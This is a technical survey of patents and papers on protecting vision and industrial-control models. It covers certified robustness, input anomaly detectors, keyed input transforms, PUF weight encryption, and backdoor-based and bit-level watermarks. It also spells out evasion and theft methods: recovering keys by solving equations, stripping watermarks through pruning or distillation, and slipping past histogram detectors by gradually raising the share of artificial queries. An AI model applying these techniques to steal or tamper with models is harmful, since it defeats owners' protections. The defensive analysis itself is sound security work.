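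Graphics cards are faster because they process many copies at once. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image for 100,000 runs, but only 0.15 seconds to take a vote over 100. The vote gives the answer without the radius. A carmaker could therefore certify test images in the laboratory and only take votes on the road, but the laboratory results would not guarantee anything about a new image. With 100 runs, the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of the test images. An attacker can cause more of these close votes by altering an image so that two classes receive almost equal shares of the vote.

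Faster methods replace most of the runs with an estimate:

- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and calculate approximately how noise would affect its last layer. They then draw random class probabilities instead of noisy images. On a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster.
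- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the noisy runs, so a new image needs only one run of that network.
- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes cheaper certificates with a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over many images but not necessarily for each one.

A 494-fold speed-up would reduce 1,000 seconds to about two seconds, which is still too slow for a moving car. If the comparison is with 10,000 runs, the faster method would take 0.2 seconds. Lin and colleagues argue that their guarantee remains valid, but the guarantee depends on how closely the approximation matches the real network under noise.

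Lipschitz networks fit the deadline best because they give certificates "at the cost of a single forward pass" (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). But a carmaker would have to replace its network with one of this type. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers could also loosen the limits on the layers, so the carmaker would have to recalculate them for the version on the chip.

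The safe mode in claim 30 suits slower equipment. A door lock with face recognition can take a second for 100 runs, and some inspection stations have ten seconds for each part. In a car, the controller would also switch to safe mode too often. If it required a radius of 0.5, the 2019 classifier could trigger safe mode on up to half of all ordinary images, and the 2025 one on up to a quarter. A classifier with fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes should trigger it less often. The application suggests setting the threshold according to the sensor's noise, for example from a table of temperature and humidity. That would trigger safe mode less often, but the threshold may be too low to stop an attacker.

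### What the guarantee leaves out

A certified radius of 0.64 is tiny compared with a sticker. If a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of the three colour values by 100 levels, the size of the change is

√7,500 × 100/255 = 34,

or 53 times the radius. Spread evenly over a whole 640-by-640 image, a change of 0.64 amounts to only 0.15 levels per value. Larger images can tolerate more noise, as the 2019 paper points out, because the eye and the network can average over more pixels. A designer can then choose a larger σ and certify a larger radius, but hardly one that covers a sticker.

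Rotating a sign by a few degrees also changes many pixels by a large amount, although the rotation looks harmless to a person. Researchers have developed separate guarantees for rotations, brightness changes and shifts, so a designer has to choose in advance which of these to cover.

The guarantee also applies to a classifier's choice among classes, but a pedestrian detector first has to find the pedestrian. If the detector smoothed only the classification of each box, a manipulated image could still prevent it from drawing a box around the pedestrian.

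Sensor spoofing feeds false signals to a camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The controller then certifies its answer for a false scene. The certified radius measures how much the image could change without changing the answer, but not whether the answer is right. The certificate also does not protect against a backdoor that a hardware fault triggers, because that attack leaves the image unchanged.

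### neurocat's patent on the statistics of normal data

The German company neurocat looks for signs of manipulation instead of certifying answers. Its Chinese patent CN 114616568, which Arsen, Gersner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defensive generator, method and computer readable storage medium for preventing attack*, has a priority date of 14 October 2019, and the Chinese patent office published the grant on 8 May 2026. The method builds a defence module from data such as normal camera images:

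1. Divide the data into blocks. The user can set their size and spacing.
2. Calculate a key value for each block, such as its average, median or variance.
3. Determine how these values are distributed in normal data.
4. Use the distribution, and optionally a threshold, to configure the module.
5. Place the module in front of the network, where it flags suspicious inputs, converts them into harmless ones, or both.

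Suppose a block of plain road surface has the brightness values 100, 102, 101 and 101. Its average is 101 and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 0.5. An attacker adds 4 to the first and third values and subtracts 4 from the others, giving 104, 98, 105 and 97. The average is still 101, but the variance has risen to 12.5, so a module could detect this attack by checking variances but not by checking averages alone.

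Claim 1 also requires the generator to receive an instruction on whether the conversion uses all the data, a random subset or a subset chosen by importance. A rival whose module only raises an alarm and whose generator receives no such instruction would appear to avoid the claim.

This check needs one pass over the image rather than hundreds of runs of the network, so it could be fast enough for use in a car. It resembles Bosch's checks for artificial copying queries and has the same difficulty with real photographs. A sticker photographed by a real camera may have much the same statistics as an advertisement on a bus, and rain or low sun can make a harmless image look abnormal.

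Bouhlal and Brust, of the German Aerospace Center, provide some support for using image statistics. They trained a detector on three kinds of measurement from a Jetson AGX Orin: properties of the image, the network's internal behaviour, and the board's power use, temperature and load. The image properties contributed most to detection. The network's behaviour helped with some attacks, and the hardware readings were too noisy to help much.

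Their attacks included strong blur and inverted colours, which change an image's statistics considerably. None of the attacks they list was designed to evade the detector as well as mislead the network. An attacker who has opened a controller and read the module's thresholds could search for a harmful pattern that keeps each block's variance within the normal range. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which researchers bypassed ten detection methods. According to the neurocat patent, there can be an unlimited number of different defence modules. This could stop an attacker from reusing one pattern everywhere, but the manufacturer would have to install different modules in different cars.

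## Siemens's patents for models that control machines

When a firm sells a machine with a trained model inside, the buyer receives the model too. TRUMPF, a German maker of sheet-metal machines, used millions of machine hours and years of measurements to develop a model that finds good settings for laser cutting. Klaus Bauer, its head of research, warns in Hannover Messe's *We Can Manipulate Any AI* (2025) that anyone who copied the model would gain the company's advantage without the effort.

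The thief may be the customer or a rival that rebuilds the whole machine. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, point out that such a rival puts its main effort into the hardware, because it can copy the software and the model. They cite an estimate that product and brand piracy costs 6.4 billion euros a year in Germany.

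Siemens makes controllers for factories and power plants. Four of its patent filings deal with models that one company trains and another uses:

| Document | Published | Idea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP 3291029 | March 2018 | The customer disguises its data before the model's maker receives them | Granted in Europe, China and the US |
| EP 4198782 | June 2023 | The model works only with signals transformed with a key | Application |
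| WO 2023/180061 | September 2023 | The weights carry a watermark and an encrypted correction | International application |
| EP 4300360 | January 2024 | A test module checks whether the model's outputs look normal | Application |

### Signals transformed with a key

EP 4198782, filed in December 2021, makes a stolen model useless to anyone without the key. The European Patent Office's record of *Method for Preventing the Use of Machine Learning Modules and Prevention System* (2023) summarises the method:

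1. The supplier reads in a key meant for one particular machine controller.
2. A transformation function uses the key to convert the training signals.
3. The supplier trains the model on the converted signals and sends it to the controller.
4. The controller converts every new reading with the same key before passing it to the model.

The summary leaves the transformation open. An earlier Siemens patent suggests multiplying the data by a random matrix, and a very small matrix is enough to show the principle. Suppose a turbine's controller reads a speed of 4 and a temperature of 3, in suitable units, and the correct valve opening in percent is

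5 × speed + 2 × temperature = 26.

The key consists of the four numbers 2, 1, 1 and 1, which turn each reading into two new values:

t₁ = 2 × speed + 1 × temperature = 11

t₂ = 1 × speed + 1 × temperature = 7.

A model trained on these values learns the rule 3 × t₁ − t₂, which gives 33 − 7 = 26. With the wrong key 1, 2, 3 and 1, or with untransformed readings, the same model gives a different answer:

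| Key | Values the model receives | Valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11, 7 | 26% |
| Wrong | 10, 15 | 15% |
| None | 4, 3 | 9% |

A wrong key produces no error message, so the turbine would run with its valve at 15%. A wrong key can also give the correct output by chance, as when both keys give 25% for a speed of 3 and a temperature of 5. A controller should therefore test several signals with known correct outputs before it starts the machine, especially after a technician has replaced a part.

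Unlike encrypting the weights, this method keeps the original weights out of memory while the network runs. The memory contains only the weights 3 and −1, which don't work without the key. The transformation also adds little computing time. For the 50 sensors of Beckhoff's levitating carrier, it would take 2,500 multiplications per step.

With a matrix, the supplier would not have to train a new model for each customer. It could calculate the weights 3 and −1 from the original 5 and 2 by applying the inverse of the matrix to the first layer.

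### Solving for the key

Someone who sees enough readings both before and after a linear transformation can calculate the key. If the attacker calls the four unknown numbers a, b, c and d and observes that the readings (4, 3) become (11, 7) and that (1, 1) become (3, 2), then

4a + 3b = 11 and a + b = 3, so a = 2 and b = 1;

4c + 3d = 7 and c + d = 2, so c = 1 and d = 1.

With 50 sensors, there are 2,500 unknown numbers. Each pair of readings supplies 50 equations, so the attacker needs only 50 sufficiently different pairs. The levitating carrier's controller processes 50 readings in 12.5 milliseconds, but successive readings are so similar that an attacker would have to record for longer.

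Storing the key in a hardware security module prevents attackers from reading it, but they can still calculate it if the transformed signals pass through ordinary memory. Hiding only the transformation and the first layer would not be enough, because together they produce the same results as the original first layer. An attacker who sees the readings and those results can solve for the original weights. The designer would have to run the whole model in protected memory. A motor-control network with 1,400 weights might fit there, but the transformation would then add little because the model would already be hidden.

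A nonlinear transformation, for example one that also squares or multiplies some of the readings, makes the equations much harder to solve. The attacker could still train a second network to imitate the transformation, but would need many more pairs and would get only an approximation. Ordinary encryption would also prevent this, but it would turn temperatures of 4.00 and 4.01 into two unrelated numbers, so a model could not apply what it learned about one to the other. The transformation has to preserve enough structure for training, which an attacker can also use.

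A thief who has only the model file sees no pairs. But a thief who also has recordings from a similar machine could place an untrained layer in front of the stolen model and train that layer until the outputs were right. In the turbine example, the added layer would have four weights.

### Earlier work with keyed images

Researchers had published the basic idea before Siemens filed. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) divides images into blocks, uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels in each block, and trains a classifier on the shuffled images. With the correct key, the classifier was almost as accurate as an unprotected one, but a wrong key made it much less accurate. The paper also reports that the protection withstood attempts to guess the key and to retrain the model.

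*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) compared several transformations on three standard image collections, using blocks 2 to 16 pixels wide. Shuffling larger blocks made the model less useful to thieves but also less accurate for authorised users. Combining transformations increased the number of possible keys and slightly reduced accuracy. In November 2021, a month before Siemens filed, *Protection of SVM Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access* (2021) applied the principle to a support vector machine, which is not a neural network.

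Larger blocks make it harder for a thief to find the key by trying every possibility. If a key rearranges the colour values within a block, there are about 479 million possible keys for a block of 2 by 2 pixels, which has 12 values, and about 10⁶¹ for a block of 4 by 4 pixels, which has 48. But shuffling is also a linear transformation, so a thief who saw a few images before and after shuffling could work out the key, however large the blocks are.

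The patent office's search report for EP 4198782 lists none of these papers. The papers concern images rather than machine signals, and Siemens could argue that sending the model to a machine controller with its own key goes beyond them. A competitor could still submit them to the examiner while the application is pending. The European Patent Office's record shows the European application and an international one, but no grant.

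### Hiding the customer's data from the model's maker

The search report cites Siemens's own earlier invention, EP 3291029, as a reason to doubt that some of the new claims involve an inventive step. According to the European Patent Office's record of *Method and System for Controlling a Technical System* (2022), Siemens filed the earlier application in August 2016 and received the European patent in May 2022. China granted its version in August 2022 and the United States in January 2023. The European patent can last until August 2036 if Siemens keeps paying the renewal fees.

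In this invention, the model stays on its maker's computer. The customer's controller transforms its readings, sends them to the maker and receives control data back. According to the US version, *Method and device for controlling a technical system using a control model* (2023), this denies the customer access to the model and the maker access to the original readings.

The patent describes two ways to create the transformation:

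- The customer gives the maker its training data in readable form. The maker trains the transformation and the model, and the customer disguises only the later data.
- The customer creates the transformation and sends only transformed data, for training as well as operation.

The maker can also train a single network and cut it in two at a layer with fewer neurons than there are inputs. The customer receives the first part as the transformation, and the maker keeps the second. Suppose the turbine network were cut at a single neuron that calculates 5 × speed + 2 × temperature. For a speed of 4 and a temperature of 3, the maker would receive only the number 26, which a speed of 2 and a temperature of 8 would also give.

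If the maker has seen the training data, it knows which of these combinations is more likely. If the customer uses a secret matrix instead, a maker that learns a few original readings, perhaps from an acceptance test, can solve for the matrix as before.

Claim 1 of the US patent requires the model to run in an area separate from the customer's controller, so a supplier that installs its model on that controller would not literally infringe the claim. Running the model separately requires a network connection and time for each answer to arrive. This suits a turbine setting that changes every few seconds, but not a carrier that needs new commands every 250 microseconds.

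Federated learning is a different approach to the same problem. Each plant trains on its own data and shares only what the model has learned. hitech reports that a single model for sites such as Siemens's plants in Erlangen and Amberg has to be a compromise, and that researchers at Siemens Austria have patented a version that adapts to each site.

### A watermark with an encrypted correction

WO 2023/180061, *Method for Preventing the Theft of Artificial Neural Networks, and Protection System*, by von Beuningen, Scharinger and colleagues, describes a way to protect the weights instead of the input signals. The supplier changes selected weights so that they carry a watermark, a hidden mark for recognising copies. It also calculates and encrypts compensating weights that undo the changes. An authorised controller decrypts the compensating weights and uses them to restore the original weights.

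For example, the supplier might change a weight from 37 to 45 and encrypt the correction, −8. The authorised controller calculates 45 − 8 = 37, while a thief without the key has to use 45. The owner can later check whether a suspected copy contains the marked weights.

A normal watermark must be small enough not to harm the model. This one could be large, because authorised users never run the network with the marked weights. It could therefore make a stolen file inaccurate as well as recognisable. But the controller has to restore the original weights before it runs the network, so a thief who reads them from memory at that point gets an accurate copy without the watermark.

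### One key in every S7 controller

The security of any method that relies on a key depends on how many devices share that key. In 2013 Siemens added encryption to its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers, which are used in factories worldwide, and built one private key into each product family. Siemens acknowledged in *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) that an attacker could recover this key from a single controller and use it against the rest of the family. The vulnerability, CVE-2022-38465, is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

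Researchers at Claroty, a security company for industrial equipment, had recovered the key. Claroty's *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* explains that the team used an earlier software flaw to get the key from a controller's protected memory, because the key was not in the software files that Siemens distributed. They did not need to open the chip or disturb its voltage.

An attacker with the key and a copy of a controller's project file or memory card could read the passwords and other keys stored there. An attacker on the factory network could intercept and change the data passing between the controller and its operator panels. According to Claroty, an attacker could also recover a controller's password and take full control of it, whatever protection level the customer had set.

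Siemens explained that in 2013 there was no practical way to manage changing keys in industrial control systems, and that the extra work for customers had not seemed justified. Newer versions use an individual password for each device and TLS 1.3, a standard protocol for encrypted connections. To fix the vulnerability, customers had to install new firmware and also convert each controller's project and load it again. Siemens planned no fix for one PC-based controller. When it published its explanation, it knew of no attacks that had used the key, but considered misuse increasingly likely.

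The S7 key protected configurations and communication, not neural networks, but a supplier that used one key for every copy of its model would take the same risk and have the same work replacing the key. With EP 4198782, separate keys stop a thief from using a scrapped controller's key to run a model file taken from another customer. They don't help if the thief has the model and the key from the same controller.

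### Binding a model to one machine

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations, so even a faithful copy of the machine responds differently. The controller can use the response as a key without having to store the key. The European Patent Office placed EP 4198782 in a class that includes keys derived from device identifiers or physical characteristics, so Siemens may have intended to derive a key in a similar way.

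Dorfmeister's group at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria uses a PUF to encrypt some of a network's weights. The group first published the method in 2024. For each chosen weight, the program sends the circuit a random question, called a challenge, and combines the response with the weight bit by bit. The result has a 1 wherever the two differ:

| Step | Bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
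| Original weight | 00100101 | 37 |
| Response of the right machine | 10110010 | |
| Encrypted weight | 10010111 | −105 |
| Response of a cloned machine | 01101100 | |
| Weight restored on the clone | 11111011 | −5 |

The right machine repeats the operation with its own response and gets 37 back. The clone calculates with −5.

Dorfmeister and colleagues tested four small networks, which recognised handwritten digits, clothing, spoken commands and the mood of film reviews. They encrypted randomly chosen weights in one layer of each. Accuracy dropped significantly when they encrypted 5% of the layer and approached chance at higher percentages. The review classifier reached chance at 10 to 20%. The researchers consider encrypting about 20% sufficient. The digit network regained its full accuracy when it was decrypted with the right machine's responses, but decrypting it with a clone's responses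 could make it less accurate than leaving it encrypted.

These experiments used a simulated PUF, and the researchers did not measure running time. If the controller decrypts the weights once at start-up, the method delays only the start. The encrypted layer of the digit network has 100,352 weights, so 20% is about 20,000. If a real circuit needed 0.1 milliseconds per response, restoring them would take two seconds.

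Each encrypted weight also needs 12 bytes to store its position and challenge. The paper gives a total of about 2.3 megabytes for the digit network, but its figures imply only about 0.24 megabytes. Storing the same data for 20% of the weights in the pedestrian detector described earlier would take 27 megabytes, more than twice the size of the compressed model. A designer could avoid this overhead by using one response as the key for an ordinary cipher.

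A real PUF has problems that the simulation left out. Some responses change slightly with temperature or age. The controller therefore needs error correction, because a single wrong bit can ruin a floating-point weight. If the part containing the PUF fails, the supplier has to encrypt the original model again for the replacement, and the machine can't run until the new file arrives.

Dorfmeister and colleagues make copied models inaccurate instead of unusable, because a thief may take longer to notice the protection. This is harmless for a review classifier, but a robot arm controlled by an inaccurate copy could injure someone working next to it. A model that doesn't start without the right response would be safer.

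The method protects the model file, for example in a backup or an update, but not against someone who can run programs on the right machine, because they can query the PUF themselves or read the decrypted weights from memory. *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian centre SCCH, describes a later prototype, built with partner companies, that keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only as the network runs. It encrypts the most influential weights instead of random ones. If the two-second figure applied to the levitating carrier, it would be impossible to decrypt that many weights with separate PUF responses in every 250-microsecond step. SCCH also tried a block cipher, which protected the weights better than the bit-by-bit method and was only slightly slower.

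SCCH names retraining as a major threat. A thief with some training data could relearn the encrypted weights, as after a partial side-channel extraction.

TRUMPF and the security company asvin are working on a related idea in a project called KI Fogger. They train the model with what is in effect a backdoor, so that it gives useful cutting parameters only when a request contains a secret key. In October 2025, Hannover Messe gave no test results but said that the first might follow at its next trade fair.

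### Detecting theft from the model's outputs

A customer who owns the right machine and has a working key can still record the model's answers and train a copy on them. Tokic, von Beuningen and Scharinger (2024) point out in *Verfahren zur Diebstahlerkennung von Maschinenlernmodulen sowie Diebstahlmeldesystem* that the copy will usually not carry a watermark from the original's weights. Their application, EP 4300360, therefore describes a way to detect the copying while it happens, rather than by examining a finished copy.

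The supplier records the model's outputs during normal operation or takes them from the training data. It sorts them into ranges and counts how many fall into each. The resulting histogram goes into a test module, which the supplier packs into the same software container as the model. On the customer's controller, the module builds a new histogram and calculates its distance from the stored one, for example as

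D = √Σ(h₁ − h₂)²,

where h₁ and h₂ are the shares of outputs in the same range. If D exceeds a threshold, the module raises an alarm. In an invented example with three ranges of valve opening, the threshold might be 0.3:

| Situation | Low | Medium | High | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored histogram | 70% | 25% | 5% | |
| Normal operation in cold weather | 55% | 35% | 10% | 0.19 |
| Normal operation with a new product | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.37 |
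| Random test signals from a copier | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0.46 |

The module would flag the copier, but it would also flag the customer who had started making a new product. The application includes no experiments, so it does not show how often this would happen. Under a dependent claim, the module can restrict or switch off the model, so a false alarm could stop production.

Tokic and colleagues also propose measuring how certain the model is, for example by the gap between its two strongest outputs, because artificial signals often produce uncertain answers. The module can take into account that some uncertainty is normal. A model may give similar scores to "apple" and "pear", but similar scores for "apple" and "aeroplane" are suspicious.

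The method needs no retraining and works with finished models from other companies, including models that are not neural networks. It needs to run the model only once per input, while some of Bosch's methods for recognising artificial images need more runs. Like those methods, it fails against someone who copies the model by feeding it real recordings, because these produce a normal histogram.

Even a copier who needs artificial signals can hide them among genuine ones. If half the signals are artificial, D falls to half of 0.46, or 0.23. Almost two thirds of the signals could be artificial before D reached this threshold. Another dependent claim covers updating the stored histogram when D is small, so that the module can adapt to gradual changes in the machine. A copier could exploit this by gradually raising the share of artificial signals, because the stored histogram would shift with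 them.

The alarm also has to reach the supplier. The application describes a second customer who downloads the container from an app store to copy the model. That customer could run the container on an offline computer, where only restricting the model would have any effect.

The European Patent Office's record of *Method for Theft Detection in Machine Learning Modules and Theft Detection System* (2024) lists no grant. Its search report cites two papers against the inventive step, both on detecting attempts to copy a model through its answers. PRADA, the method in the 2019 paper, examines the distribution of distances between a user's queries. Siemens can argue that its module examines outputs instead and is supplied with the model. The 2018 paper, by Manish Kesarwani and colleagues, estimates how much individual users and groups have learned, using information gain as one measure. This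 paper could also be a problem for Bosch's US 2023/0050484, which relies on the same measure.

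## NXP's patents and its watermarking tool

A supplier that cannot stop others from copying its model may still want to prove the copying. The Dutch chip maker NXP holds patents on a way to do this and offers a tool for it, so readers can compare its claims with a working product. NXP launched the tool, eIQ Model Watermarking, in January 2023 (Sowery, *NXP protects machine learning IP with eIQ Model Watermarking*, 2023).

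NXP's watermarking tool gives a model a watermark that the owner can later test for. The watermark proves copying afterwards but does not prevent it, and the stolen model works as well as the original. Siemens's histogram of outputs, by contrast, is meant to raise an alarm while the copying is going on.

### A secret drawing in the training data

NXP filed US patent 11,809,531, *Method for watermarking a machine learning model* (2023), in February 2020 and received it in November 2023. Its example uses the ten-class photo set CIFAR-10:

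1. Select 500 of the 5,000 boat pictures in the training data.
2. Lay a simple line drawing, such as a house, over each of them. Shift it by up to three pixels and vary its size, angle and transparency from picture to picture.
3. Label these pictures "car" and add them to the training data.
4. Lay other drawings over 250 boat pictures, keep the label "boat", and add those as well.
5. Train the network on everything.

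The finished network recognises ordinary pictures of boats but classifies a boat as a car if the house is drawn over it. To test a suspected copy, the owner runs it on such marked pictures and counts how often it outputs "car". In NXP's experiments, the watermarked network output "car" for more than 95% of the marked pictures.

The decoy drawings in step 4 make the watermark more specific. Without them, the network might learn to label a boat as a car whenever the image contains any black lines, and another developer's watermark could trigger the same answer. NXP found that decoys reduced this effect but did not say by how much.

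The technique of planting answers was already known when NXP filed. The literature listed in the patent includes two 2018 papers on using it to watermark networks and a 2017 paper on using it as an attack, called a backdoor. NXP's claims therefore need something extra. Claim 1 requires the drawing's position or shape to vary between pictures, which NXP says makes the drawing harder for a thief to reconstruct. Claim 21 requires decoys but not this variation.

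### How closely the tool matches the claims

According to NXP's *eIQ Watermarking Extension*, the developer picks a "base class" and a "target class" and uploads a secret drawing. The tool produces the marked images, and the developer trains the network on them. In NXP's example, the network recognises playing cards, and an ace with a cow drawn over it counts as a jack. NXP's *Walkthrough* recommends marking 10 to 20% of the dataset, and at least 40 images.

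| Element of claim 21 | The tool |
|---|---|
| Labelled training images | The developer's own or a public dataset |
| A drawing inserted into some of them | The secret drawing on base-class images |
| A different label for these images | The target class |
| More images from the same class | Base-class images for the decoys |
| Several other drawings on these images | At least one decoy, more if the developer wishes |
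| Training on all the images | Left to the developer |

The tool closely matches claim 21 when the developer uploads two or more decoys. With only one decoy, it arguably lacks the claim's "plurality of pixel patterns". The match with claim 1 is less certain because the documentation does not mention shifting or rotating the drawing. It specifies a drawing about as large as the images, which leaves little room to move it.

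The tool also includes a step that is not in claim 21. It lays the secret drawing over some images from other classes and keeps their true labels, so that the network learns to react to the drawing only when it appears on an image from the base class.

Large drawings more closely resemble those in two later NXP filings. US patent 11,699,208, also titled *Method for watermarking a machine learning model* (2023), covers scaling the drawing to the box around an object and making some parts of the drawing more transparent than others. Application US 2023/0029578 (2023), the third filing with that title, describes a single semi-transparent drawing that covers the whole image, which also works for very small objects. The tool accepts data for object detectors, but its documentation does not explain where it places the drawing in the images, so it is unclear which filing applies.

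NXP still offered the tool in 2026. Its documentation was online in July, and in August the product page, *eIQ® Model Watermarking Technology*, included a download and listed the supported processors, from the i.MX 8 to the i.MX 95. The watermark is part of the weights and takes no extra memory or computing time, so it should work on other makers' chips too.

### How many planted answers prove a copy?

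Suppose a suspected copy gives the planted label for 16 of 20 test images. If an unrelated model gives that label with probability p for each image, and the images are independent, its chance of giving it at least k times in n images is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With ten classes, one might set p to 0.1, as if the model guessed. The chance of 16 or more planted labels is then about 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, or one in three trillion.

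But an unrelated model does not guess. NXP expects it to see through the drawing and name the true class, in which case p is far below 0.1. If the drawing hides the hull of a boat and adds something like a car window, p could be far higher. The patent's own test asks only whether "most" of the images receive the planted label, which for 20 images means 11:

| Chance per image | At least 16 of 20 | At least 11 of 20 |
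|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3 trillion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 180,000 | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 41% |
| 60% | 5% | 76% |
| 95% | 99.7% | Almost certain |

The last row describes an intact copy, which passes either test. A copy that has partly lost the watermark and gives the planted label only 60% of the time would usually pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. NXP's walkthrough does not recommend a threshold.

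The images are not independent either. All 20 show the same class under the same drawing, so a model that misclassifies one of them as a car will probably misclassify most of the others too. If the results were perfectly correlated, the 20 images would provide no more evidence than one.

The owner can avoid these assumptions by testing unrelated models. If none of 100 independently trained models gives the planted label 16 times, the owner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of comparable models would, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This bound is much weaker than one in three trillion, but it is based on measurement. The owner should also test the suspected copy on the same images without the drawing, and with decoys, to rule out that the model simply confuses boats and cars.

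In US 2023/0029578, the preferred target class is so different from the others that a normally trained model would be very unlikely to choose it, so the ace and the jack are a poor pair by that standard.

### A planted error in a car

The watermark deliberately trains the detector to misclassify objects that carry a particular drawing, so it needs care in a pedestrian detector. If the base class were "pedestrian", anyone who discovered the drawing could print it on a jacket to try to make the detector misclassify the wearer. One version of US 11,699,208 removes the box and label from the marked objects, so that the network treats them as background and doesn't report them. A carmaker should never do this with pedestrians. It could choose two classes that don't affect braking, such as litter bins and benches, if the detector has any.

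The owner also needs to see the suspected copy's outputs. NXP says the owner can feed in test images directly or through a camera. This would work with a rival's car that shows recognised speed limits on its dashboard, but with a pedestrian detector, the owner might see only whether the car brakes.

### Removing the watermark

A thief who suspects a watermark can alter the model in several ways:

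- Fine-tuning continues the training on the thief's own images. If none of them contains the drawing, nothing directly teaches the network to give up the planted answer, but the weights behind it may still drift.
- Pruning deletes weights or neurons that contribute little. Neurons that respond only to the drawing stay silent on normal images, so a thief may delete them without knowing what they do.
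- Quantization may also weaken the watermark, so the owner should repeat the test on the 8-bit version before delivery.
- Distillation trains a new network on the old one's answers, as in the substitute attacks that Bosch's patents address.

Distillation is the most serious threat because the new network may not inherit anything that the thief's queries don't reveal. If the thief never queries the original with an image of a boat with a house over it, the planted answer never appears in the new training data. NXP states that the watermark survives such cloning, but its documentation contains no test results.

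*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which NXP's patent lists, gives contrary evidence. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a substitute on a watermarked model's labels for public images, and the watermark did not survive. They did not test NXP's tool. A developer can test a particular model by cloning it before release and checking the clone for the watermark.

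A thief can also search for the watermark. Neural Cleanse and STRIP both found image triggers in tests by Hommes and colleagues, but NXP's watermark may be harder to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change, and the watermark's drawing can cover the whole image. STRIP mixes images, which may hide the base-class object that the watermark needs. If STRIP did work, the thief's product could use it to detect the owner's test images and give normal outputs for them.

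*On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) proposes checking the k most probable classes rather than only the first. Suppose a copy with a weakened watermark classifies a marked image of a boat as 60% boat and 30% car. A normal test finds nothing because the top class is "boat", but "car" in second place is still suspicious if unrelated models rank it much lower. The paper reports that the method withstood a wide range of attacks. However, the owner needs the copy's probabilities for this test, and a thief can withhold them or add noise.

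### Forging a watermark

Somebody can also falsely accuse an innocent rival. Trying 1,000 drawings on each of the 90 possible pairs of ten classes takes 90,000 tests. Even with p at 10%, there is about a 6% chance that at least one combination produces 11 planted answers out of 20. An accuser with access to the rival's weights can instead calculate a pattern that misleads the network, as for an adversarial example.

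The owner therefore has to show that the drawing, the classes and the threshold were fixed before the suspected copy existed. NXP's tool emails the developer a report as a time-stamped record.

A thief may also add a second watermark to the stolen model and claim to own it. NXP points out that this leaves the first watermark in place. The copy then contains both watermarks, while the original contains only the owner's, so testing both models shows which came first.

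### Texas Instruments' bits in the weights

*Machine learning model with watermarked weights*, by Jones, Poddar and colleagues, describes a watermark that does not depend on the model's answers. The Texas Instruments application, US 2022/0012312, became patent 11,704,391 in July 2023. The method replaces the last bits of the weights with bits of the owner's signature. For example, writing a 0 into the last place of the 8-bit weight 37 (00100101 in binary) changes it to 36, which hardly affects the result.

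More hidden bits leave room for a longer signature but cost accuracy. For each layer, the method tries several arrangements and keeps the one with the best score:

score = accuracy − 0.03 × (remaining weight bits / all weight bits).

With 8-bit weights, hiding one bit per weight subtracts 0.03 × 7/8 = 0.02625, and hiding two subtracts 0.0225. The method therefore uses the second bit if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.375 percentage points.

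The patent also describes using the watermark to prevent unauthorized use of the model. Before delivery, the method scrambles other bits to make the model inaccurate. The user's device reads the hidden bits, compares them with a signature that the user supplies, and unscrambles the weights if enough bits match.

This lock has an obvious weakness because the weight file contains the signature. A thief who knows the method can read the last bits and supply them as the key. The file's metadata may even include their location. The claims do not require a separate secret for unscrambling, so a designer would have to add one.

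Someone who copies the unscrambled weights from memory can erase the watermark by writing random values into their last bits. The owner chose those bits because changing them does little harm, so the thief loses little accuracy. Rounding the weights to fewer bits or briefly fine-tuning the model can also erase the watermark, and a substitute trained on the model's answers never contains it. NXP's planted answers are more robust against small changes to the weights, and the owner can test for them without opening the suspected device.

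### NXP's other patents

Besides its patent application on power analysis, NXP has patented several ways of protecting models or recognising copies. *Method for making a machine learning model more difficult to copy* (Michiels and Derks, 2020; US 10,769,310) starts with the network's architecture and hidden layers. Its classification includes chips that resist analysis and circuits for neural networks. Such a measure could obstruct someone who copies the chip, but not someone who trains a substitute model.

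#### Comparing two models

*Method for determining if a machine learning model has been copied* (Veshchikov, Bos and Friedberger, 2022, US 11,409,845) describes how to use a model's answers to reproduce a chosen picture. The owner divides the picture's data into short groups of bits and assigns each group to one of the model's output classes. With eight classes, each class can stand for three bits. The owner can then encode 101 011 with one input that the model puts in class 5 and another that it puts in class 3. A copy that receives the whole sequence of inputs should return the picture.

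An unrelated model would also return the picture if the inputs were easy, because both models would classify them correctly. The inputs must therefore include some that the original misclassifies in a characteristic way. A test that requires a perfect picture would also miss approximate copies. A copy that agrees with the original on 93.2% of inputs, like the one that Coqueret and colleagues extracted, has less than a 0.1% chance of matching all of 100 independent answers.

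*Method for detecting if a machine learning model has been copied* (Bos, Friedberger and colleagues, 2023, US 11,586,989) describes comparing the outputs of a hidden layer in the owner's model with those in the suspected copy. The owner can also combine the inputs and these outputs into a "seal" and compare it with a seal from the suspected copy. The owner discloses only part of the model's calculation, which is useful when a court or a rival's expert observes the comparison.

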